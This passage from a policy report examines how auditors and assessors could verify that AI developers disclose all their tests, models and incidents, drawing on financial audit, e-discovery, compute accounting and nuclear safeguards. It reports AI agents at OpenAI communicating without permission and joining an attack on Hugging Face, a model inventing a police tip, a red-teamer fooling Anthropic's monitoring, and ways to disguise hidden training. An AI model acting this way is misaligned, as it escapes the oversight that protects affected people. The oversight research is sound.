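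A company could make it harder to leave models out of the inventory by tying it to access controls. The system that grants permissions would require an entry with the model's name, task, start date and supervisor before letting the model change training code or generate training data. This would work like the rule that researchers must register a clinical trial before the first patient enrols, except that software would enforce it. An auditor could then compare the list of permissions with the inventory and ask about any model that appeared in only one of them.

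## Tests for missing records

A register helps only if the company made one and entered everything in it. Auditors, litigators, statisticians and weapons inspectors often have to look for omissions without such a register. They compare what someone has disclosed with other evidence, so their results depend on how complete and independent that evidence is.

### Tracing records to the report

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US audit regulator's standard on evidence, distinguishes two claims that a company makes about its accounts. Existence means that the recorded assets and transactions are real, and completeness means that the accounts include everything they should. Auditors test existence by picking entries from the accounts and looking for the invoice or delivery behind each one. They test completeness in the opposite direction, picking items that should be in the accounts and checking whether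 they are there, according to the Australian guidance in AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*.

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2017) gives the example of money that a company owes its suppliers. An auditor who checks only the recorded debts will never find an unrecorded one. To find unrecorded debts, it makes more sense to look at payments made after year-end, unpaid invoices, suppliers' own statements, and records of goods that arrived without a matching invoice. Auditors still make the mistake of checking recorded debts against invoices instead of looking for unrecorded ones, which the professional body ACCA lists among problems in audits.

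The hypothetical developer that ran 40 tests and published 12 would pass a test of existence, because an assessor could trace each of the 12 results back to its log. If the developer claimed to have published every test, the assessor could check that claim by starting from the records of the job scheduler, the software that allots computing time to each task. Picking three of the 40 tests at random would expose an omission about 98% of the time, since the chance that all three are among the published 12 is (12 × 11 × 10) / (40 × 39 × 38), or 2.2%. If the developer had left out only one test, however, a random sample of ten would miss it 75% of the time.

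An assessor could also look for missing records by starting from contractors' invoices for grading answers, or from staff requests for access to an unreleased model. Auditors sometimes write directly to third parties, for example to confirm that a contract has no secret side agreement. An assessor could ask outside testing firms whether they did any work that is missing from the system card.

The method fails if the starting records have gaps too. PCAOB's standard treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone. When auditors use data produced by the company, they must test whether the data are complete or test the controls meant to ensure this. Asking the staff is not enough by itself. If a bank's confirmation letter is unavailable, ACCA suggests watching the client log in to its online bank, in case an unfamiliar account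 appears. An assessor at an AI company might likewise watch an engineer open the job scheduler rather than accept a spreadsheet exported from it. Neither the scheduler nor the spreadsheet would show a test run on a separate machine.

The PCAOB lets auditors choose items that look suspicious or risky, but doesn't let them project the results onto the rest. Likewise, if an assessor hand-picks ten biological weapons tests and finds that two are missing from a report, they can't conclude that 20% of all tests are missing.

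Little of this seems to happen at AI companies yet. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside assurance mostly concerns security certifications and the capabilities and safeguards of particular models, and largely leaves out the company's wider controls and its internal use of models before release.

### Sampling what a search left out

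A company in a lawsuit may have to find and hand over the relevant documents among millions. Suppose a search of 1,000,000 records returns 50,000, and reviewers judge 40,000 of those relevant. To estimate what the search missed, the reviewers can read a random sample of the other 950,000. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed set.

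If a sample of 1,500 of the 950,000 unretrieved records contains 3 relevant ones, the estimated elusion (the share of unretrieved records that are relevant) is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. That implies about 1,900 relevant records were missed. With 40,000 relevant records found, estimated recall is 40,000 / 41,900, or about 95%.

With only three misses in the sample, the estimate is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 400 to 5,500 missed records, which puts recall between 88% and 99%. A judge who wanted at least 90% could not be confident that the search had achieved it. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that people who look only at the single best estimate may accept a seriously incomplete set of documents.

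*Heuristic Stopping Rules* describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Two percent of 950,000 records is 19,000, and missing that many would cut recall to 68%. The two-point margin is a worst case, though, and the sample gives a much narrower range when relevant records are rare. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) suggests reporting the size of the random sample instead of the margin. It also criticises vendors and commentators for implying that only software-assisted review needs checking, when keyword searches and human reviewers also miss records.

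An assessor who checks a random sample of 100 records and finds no omissions can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3%, not that it is zero. If the true miss rate is p, a random sample of n records contains no misses with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

That is a serious problem for AI incidents, because only a small fraction of runs contain one. Suppose a developer reports 80 incidents from a million test runs, and an assessor reads some of the remaining runs and finds no more.

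| Runs read, with no incident found | Incidents that could still be missing | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,500 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 73% |

The assessor can do better by concentrating on the runs most likely to go wrong. If 20,000 of the million runs had internet access, an assessor who read 3,000 of those and found nothing could conclude that the group contained at most about 20 missing incidents, but would learn nothing about the other 980,000 runs. The developer could also have another AI model read every run, but someone would still need to check a sample of the runs it cleared.

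Sampling can't find records that the company has deleted or never created. Reviewers can also overlook incidents in the sample, and if they overlook half, the true number is about twice the estimate. Somebody other than the company should draw the sample, which requires the kind of internal access that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had when they sampled records at OpenAI.

### Comparing two lists

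Outsiders who can't sample the company's records may still be able to estimate a total from two incomplete lists. Suppose a company lists 40 incidents, outsiders know of 15, and 10 are on both lists. The company has listed 10 of the outsiders' 15, or two-thirds. If it has also listed two-thirds of all incidents, there must be 60 in total:

estimated total = company's list × outsiders' list / incidents on both = 40 × 15 / 10 = 60

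The two lists together contain 45 different incidents, so about 15 are on neither. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. The biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It would be 75 with 8 incidents on both lists, and 50 with 12. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to document searches by comparing what several automated reviewers find. Its estimates fluctuate drastically at first and settle only once the reviewers have found more of the same documents.

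People must also agree on what counts as the same incident. The posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki might appear as a single incident on one list and as thousands on another.

A larger problem is dependence between the lists. The calculation assumes that being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. Suppose there were really 100 incidents, of which 30 affected other people's websites and 70 stayed inside the company. Outsiders know about 15 of the 30. The company lists 20 of the 70 internal incidents and 20 of the other 30, including 10 that outsiders know about. The lists still contain 40 and 15 incidents with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 60, which is 40 too low. The company disclosed a larger share of the incidents that outsiders could see, and the outsiders' list could not show how many internal incidents the company had withheld.

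Outsiders may also have learned about some incidents from the company. If they knew of 5 of the 10 shared incidents only because the company had disclosed them, those 5 can't help measure what the company leaves out. Removing them from the outsiders' list leaves 10 incidents, 5 of them shared, and raises the estimate to 80.

Dependence between the lists can also raise the estimate. A company might omit incidents because the press has already covered them. If it left out 5 of the 10 shared incidents, its list would shrink to 35 and the estimate would rise to 35 × 15 / 5 = 105.

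For AI incidents, the estimate will probably be too low more often than too high, because many incidents, like OpenAI's six September cases, happen where outsiders can't see them. A list compiled inside the company, such as whistleblowers' reports or engineers' repair requests, would be a better second list for such cases.

### Reconciling declared work with computing use

Training a frontier model takes so much computing that it is hard to hide from anyone who can measure the total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such totals, a method called compute accounting, to check whether states are keeping to a treaty. States or companies would declare their large computing clusters and what they used them for, and a verifier would check that the declarations were correct and complete. An incomplete declaration might leave out a whole data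 centre or some of the work in a known one, and compute accounting addresses only the second kind of omission.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and meters show that all of them were busy for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares training and test runs totalling 1.08 × 10^25 operations. If efficient software gets 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum, each chip-hour yields 1.8 × 10^18 operations, so the declared runs account for 6 million chip-hours. This leaves 1.2 million chip-hours, or 17% of the total, unexplained.

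An honest developer whose software ran at 42% efficiency would leave the same gap. If the verifier assumed 40% to be on the safe side, the declared work would seem to need 7.5 million chip-hours, more than the data centre supplied. A developer that really achieved 50% could then use 1.2 million chip-hours on a secret model without anyone noticing. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high efficiency and, if necessary, helping honest developers to reach it. The assumption matters a great deal because actual use of a chip's capacity ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work.

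They describe three ways to do the accounting, which a verifier could partly combine:

| Method | What the verifier compares | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed efficiency | Chip-hours in use with the chip-hours that declared work should need | Efficiency varies widely |
| Measured operations | Operations estimated from power use with declared operations | Energy per operation depends on the chip, the work and the cooling |
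| Physical signatures | Patterns in power or data traffic with the patterns that declared work should produce | Hidden work might imitate the expected pattern |

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills offer an independent total of the computing it used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates a customer's computing by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the number of active seconds. A customer could evade this check by splitting its work among several providers, unless the providers shared their records. A developer with its own data centres has no such bills.

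Recent experiments suggest power measurements could expose hidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detection program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a trained model, the two activities the operator had declared. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

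The program depends on clean recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of those recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would know something was wrong. A dishonest operator could do more damage by secretly training a model during the recording. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of recording used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one form of disguised training, with no alarm to warn a verifier. Testing the program with undisguised training would not have revealed the fault, because the program still flagged nearly all of it. Kimpson also used a single chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapted to the program.

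The evidence for whole data centres comes from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating rhythm of training in a facility's total power use. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated it. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale trials, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing.

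*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The newer results are consistent with this because they concern an operator that has declared it is only running trained models, so the verifier has to detect a departure from that declaration rather than identify every kind of work.

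Computing totals are much less useful for finding a withheld test. If each of the hypothetical developer's 28 unpublished tests took 500 chip-hours, together they would account for 14,000 of the example's 7.2 million, or 0.2%. No plausible estimate of efficiency is that precise, so an assessor would need records of individual jobs to find the tests.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep more detailed evidence. Devices on the cables into and out of a data centre would hash all the traffic, and the developer would have to store the originals. A verifier could later pick hashes at random and demand that the developer send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data against the developer's declared work. If 0.1% of the records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a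 96% chance of catching at least one. But a test's results might be only one record in a million, and catching that with similar confidence would take more than three million checks. The proposal is still a design, and it assumes that inspectors can make sure no other cables or radio links leave the building.

### Nuclear declarations

Comprehensive safeguards agreements require countries without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency has "the right and obligation" to verify that these declarations are correct and complete, according to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020).

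In its first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on 4 May 1992, North Korea stated that it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. It gave inspectors access to the plutonium and the liquid waste. If the declaration was true, the plutonium, the waste and the fuel's history in the reactor should all have matched. The inspectors took samples and found mismatches (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). The agency could no longer rule out that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, whether "grams or kilograms".

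The mismatch gave inspectors good reason to think that something was missing, but didn't show how much. In September 1992 North Korea let officials see the visible part of what looked like a one-storey building. Later information indicated that it had an underground level. North Korea refused to let them return to take samples or visit another site that the agency believed held nuclear waste, saying that both sites were military. On 1 April 1993 the agency's board found that the country had breached its agreement by refusing access, so the agency didn't first have to prove that hidden plutonium existed.

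South Africa, by contrast, opened every site inspectors asked to see after its agreement took effect in September 1991. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how they checked its inventory. For each enrichment plant, they calculated a balance of uranium-235, the form of uranium that weapons need. The amount that went in should equal the amount in the enriched product plus the amount left in the depleted uranium. The amounts didn't match at two plants. The inspectors thought this might be because managers had considered depleted uranium almost worthless and had not measured it carefully. Operating logs and electricity records from the older plant were consistent with its declared production, and the inspectors reported "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

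The inspectors kept looking, and a year later the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the older plant's balance was now consistent with the uranium it had received. The discrepancy at the other plant was still unresolved. The inspectors could do this work only because many records from the 1970s had survived, although safeguards agreements require countries to keep them for just five years. California's SB 53 has no general requirement to keep test logs, so an AI auditor could have much less to examine.

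Nuclear inspectors can also check past activity, because plutonium and its waste carry physical traces of how they were made. This let inspectors in 1992 test North Korea's account of the plutonium it made in 1990. Computing leaves no comparable traces, so if nobody metered a data centre's chips in March, an inspector who arrives in June has only the logs of the company or its suppliers.

On 24 March 1993, South Africa's president revealed that the country had secretly built six nuclear devices and parts of a seventh, then dismantled them. It had returned their enriched uranium to its civilian atomic energy corporation ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect, so the uranium was already in the inventory that inspectors had spent more than a year checking. The inventory covered the material and facilities South Africa had on 30 September 1991, not what it had done with them before.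 Similarly, an AI developer could give a complete list of the models it uses today without mentioning one it shut down last week.

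## Outside assessors working inside the company

South Africa let nuclear inspectors into every site they asked to see. AI companies, by contrast, mostly decide whom to let in and what to show them, so an assessor can sample logs or trace records from the job scheduler only on terms the company has accepted.

Those terms determine what the assessor can vouch for. Suppose the developer with 40 tests asks an assessor to confirm that the 12 in its system card are all the tests it ran. An assessor who sees only the files that the developer picks out may never come across the other 28. An assessor whose contract covers only the accuracy of the 12 results may notice the others in the logs but have no authority to pursue them. If the developer can delete any confidential material from the report, the assessor may discover the missing tests but be unable to tell anyone about them. To vouch for completeness,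 an assessor needs the freedom to choose which records to open, a contract that covers the whole claim, and permission to report that something is missing even if the details must stay confidential.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much an auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust.

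| Level | Typical access | Could detect | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months of testing; some internal documents; company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; samples of test logs; computing records; past incidents; staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
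| AAL-3 (high) | Years; all models; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections by several teams | Selective disclosure; small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

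In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and judged AAL-4 not yet feasible.

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion covers only the auditor's own tests, not the company's.

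An AAL-2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's internal evaluations. If it worked only from the company's list, the reproduction would show that the listed tests took place and gave the stated results. To find the 28 unpublished tests, the auditor would have to start from the test logs and computing records that AAL-2 also makes available. It would see only samples of the logs, and would be assuming that they were representative and that the company wasn't actively deceiving it.

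AAL-3 is the first level at which the paper's example conclusion is a claim of completeness, namely that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Totals of computing use can support that claim for a large training run but not for 28 small tests. Brundage and colleagues expect only auditors working at AAL-4 to detect selective disclosure by a company that is trying hard to hide it. By this account, a developer determined to conceal a small test could probably have done so in any audit feasible when they wrote.

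An audit can also examine the wrong model. A company has many models at once, including saved checkpoints, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but never examine a riskier internal model. The paper calls this "portfolio blindness" and recommends auditing the whole company. The auditor then needs an inventory of the company's models and has to check that it is complete.

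### Representation letters

Towards the end of a financial audit, the company's managers sign a representation letter stating, among other things, that they have given the auditor all relevant records and that the accounts include every transaction. The letter is an attestation, a formal statement by a responsible person that a disclosure is true and complete. Auditing standards require the letter but don't let an auditor rely on it alone.

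AI audits at AAL-1 depend heavily on such statements, including attestations about how the company trained its model. At AAL-2 and above, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves.

An attestation can be no more reliable than the signer's knowledge. If an Anthropic executive had attested in August 2026 that no model had contacted the police during testing, the statement would have been honest but false, because the company had not yet found the invented tip in its logs. An assessor who searched those logs in August might have found it. The signer also has an interest in the answer, and a signature doesn't show how thoroughly anyone searched. A random sample of logs lets an assessor put an upper limit on how many incidents could be missing.

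A signed letter is still useful because it makes a named person responsible and turns an omission into a false statement, which is easier to punish. California's SB 53, for example, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and its good-faith exception might not protect a company whose executive signed without ordering a search.

Specific letters are more useful than general ones. If a company writes, "We ran 40 tests between 1 March and 30 April, and the attached list names them all," an assessor can check the number against the logs. The statement "We have disclosed all material information" is harder to check because the company decides what was material.

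### METR's assessment of four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four.

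Some of the evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) consisted of the companies' own statements, for instance that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An outsider would probably need training records to confirm that.

A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise took three weeks and revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. No attestation could have revealed these vulnerabilities, because the company didn't know about them.

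METR's findings depend on whether it had access to each company's most capable model. If a company had held back a stronger one, METR could have underestimated what that company's agents could do. METR does not explain in its executive summary how it confirmed that it had the most capable models. Tests measure how capable a model is but can't show whether a better one exists. The methods that Brundage and colleagues describe would help. An assessor could check the computing records for a large training run with no matching model, and ask staff which model they use for their hardest work.

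The companies had no right to approve the public report, though OpenAI did have to approve METR's separate post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR sent the companies a draft of the report a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But any company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out, perhaps because it disliked what METR had found.

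The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. SB 53 is stricter about developers' own documents, requiring developers to describe and justify each redaction.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR stands by its conclusions about risk, but under the terms it accepted, it could not also have concluded that the companies had disclosed everything relevant.

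### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents communicated without permission on a shared message board, and many took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices to find out what had happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, and they took no payment from OpenAI. They measured how much of the relevant record they had, so the report is unusually informative about completeness.

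OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although related activity had begun in May and continued after 13 July. An agreement of 29 July listed seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the design of the test contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Even complete answers to the seven questions would therefore not cover most of the 80 or more losses of control that California's attorney general alleges.

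The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They had to ask for data, and OpenAI supplied additional datasets several times. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

The original plan allowed two days. During their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which are records of each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen that way would probably overrepresent agents that joined the attack, and the investigators couldn't tell from it how many relevant agents were missing.

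OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to deal with gaps in the data. For the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching the relevant tests between 7 and 13 July for transcripts that referred to the agents' main message board. This selection was easier to check because anyone with the same files could repeat the search, and nobody had to judge which transcripts were interesting. Such a search can still miss records that matter. The new set overlapped with the original 285 transcripts, and together they held about 1,300, which implies that roughly 100 of the original transcripts did not match the search.

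To find out how much the transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from a copy of the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. Financial auditors test completeness the same way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, although even if all 100 messages had matched, the true miss rate could have been as high as about 3%. Because most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, the investigators estimated that they held slightly over 90% of the activity.

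Both the search rule and the sample depended on the message board, so the test could not detect an agent that never used it. The investigators' scans suggested that only a small minority of the communication took place elsewhere. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, and some records were unreliable.

The investigators relied more on OpenAI for other points. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI also estimated that the copy of the message board contained at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents had sent through the same internal system. The estimate fitted what the investigators knew, but they did not examine it carefully. The other 95% figure is better supported because outsiders tested it themselves.

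An assessor with a complete record can still overlook what is in it. The three investigators could not read all this material in six days. Most of the transcripts were very long, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The model was also one of those under investigation, and it made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time.

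OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also wrote that both return visits had substantially deepened their understanding. But they returned at OpenAI's invitation. If the company had limited them to two days, the published report would have been based on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked.

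### How to design an embedded assessment

The work at OpenAI was an early embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, set out seven design questions for AI companies and recommend an answer to each.

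| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment |
| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should the assessment last? | Continuously |
| When should it take place? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
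| What terms should govern it? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What should assessors publish? | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who should hear about serious concerns? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually a government body |

Charnock and colleagues add that a company should grant any further request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the assessor. The company could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The assessor would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions. Under these rules, an assessor who asked for all 40 of the hypothetical developer's tests and received 12 would at least know that the company was withholding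 something and why.

The three minimum areas all concern the risks of internal AI use, so a company could do well in all three and still leave bad results out of its system cards. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover more areas over time, and the completeness of public reports would be a natural addition. An assessor who can already see test results, agent logs and incident reports would need little extra access to compare them with what the company publishes.

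### What the companies promised and agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters anonymously that both companies also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, 2026).

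Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access in October and that METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

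OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. This comes close to an audit of a company's unpublished results, but the staff will see only selected tests. They also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, which outsiders know least about. OpenAI's safety and security committee, a board committee of its parent foundation, will receive the unredacted findings.

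Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know which gaps to be suspicious of.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an engineer mentioned an unreported test and Apollo could find no record of it, OpenAI could keep the engineer's account out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

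METR's planned work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but its findings won't show whether other runs had worse problems.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argues that they don't meet Altman's commitment. Many AI safety researchers agree that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

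### Secrecy, cost and goodwill

Companies worry that assessors will learn trade secrets and take them to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the assessors work and barring an assessor from working at two companies at once, according to Reuters. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting staff and limiting what they can take off site. They argue that assessors can examine sensitive systems more securely in a company's offices than from outside. However, employees may speak less freely with a supervising colleague in the room.

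A company's trade secrets can overlap with the evidence about a model's risks, so redactions may remove what readers most need. This matters less for findings about completeness than for other findings, because an assessor could report an omission without revealing how the company trained its model or what questions it used in its tests. For example, the assessor could write that it had found records of 40 tests, that the company had published 12, and that three of the unpublished tests raised serious concerns.

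SB 53's threshold for a large company is $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost any such company at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The audit also takes up engineers' and safety staff's time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard contracts and a dedicated company liaison would reduce the burden. Skilled assessors may be harder to find than money, given that the three people on the OpenAI investigation had more data than they could read.

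Assessors' dependence on the company's goodwill is harder to fix. Companies choose their assessors, and OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff who work there. An assessor that publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the commitments "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

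Better contracts would help, because a company that has agreed to access in advance, and has no right to leave silently, would find it harder to withdraw when the findings turn bad. METR and Transluce accept no payment from OpenAI for their assessments there, and Brundage and colleagues would require AAL-3 auditors to be paid by someone other than the company. They also argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. But a company can still decline to sign a contract with such terms.

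Legislation can at least make some outside review compulsory, as Illinois will when it requires annual compliance audits from 2028. The auditors will have good reason to ask for the risk assessments and incident reports that the law covers. But if the hypothetical developer's safety framework called for only 12 of its 40 tests, the auditors might never examine the other 28.

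## How civil discovery obtains a full record

Outside assessors see what an AI company has agreed to show them, but an opponent in a US lawsuit can demand records that the company would rather not share, and a judge can punish the company for refusing. In this process, called discovery, the two sides' lawyers mostly exchange requests and answers on their own, and the judge steps in only when they disagree. The rules described here apply in federal courts, and state courts have their own.

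Suppose a retailer lets model X manage its stock records, and the model deletes them without permission. The retailer sues the hypothetical developer that ran 40 tests and published 12, claiming the developer misled it about how reliably the model follows instructions. The retailer's lawyers want "all evaluations of model X".

### Asking for every evaluation

Each side must hand over or describe, without waiting to be asked, the documents it may use to support its own case. For the developer, that could be only the 12 published results. Parties once had to describe all the potentially relevant documents they knew of, whether or not these helped them, according to official notes from 1993 reproduced by GovInfo. The current text, in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, covers only the documents a party may use to support its case.

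To get the rest, the retailer sends a written request under Rule 34. The request must describe what the retailer wants with "reasonable particularity". A careful lawyer would define "evaluation" to include abandoned runs, earlier checkpoints and tests by contractors. Otherwise the developer could decide that an abandoned run doesn't count.

Rule 26(b)(1) limits the request to material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Suppose 15 of the 40 tests concern whether the model exceeds its instructions, and the other 25 concern subjects such as chemistry and biology. A judge would probably allow discovery of the 15 but might well refuse it for the other 25. In that case, the retailer would see only 15 of the 40 tests, even if discovery worked perfectly.

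The judge decides what is proportional by weighing the money at stake, the importance of the issues, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The developer holds all the records, which favours the retailer. But if the 15 tests generated millions of pages of transcripts, the judge might order the developer to produce every result and only a sample of the transcripts.

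### Accounting for what the company withholds

The developer normally has 30 days to respond. If it objects to part of the request, it must say whether it is withholding anything because of that objection. The retailer will therefore learn whether any tests are being withheld on that basis, though not necessarily how many. The developer must also identify any electronic sources, such as old backups, that it considers too costly to search.

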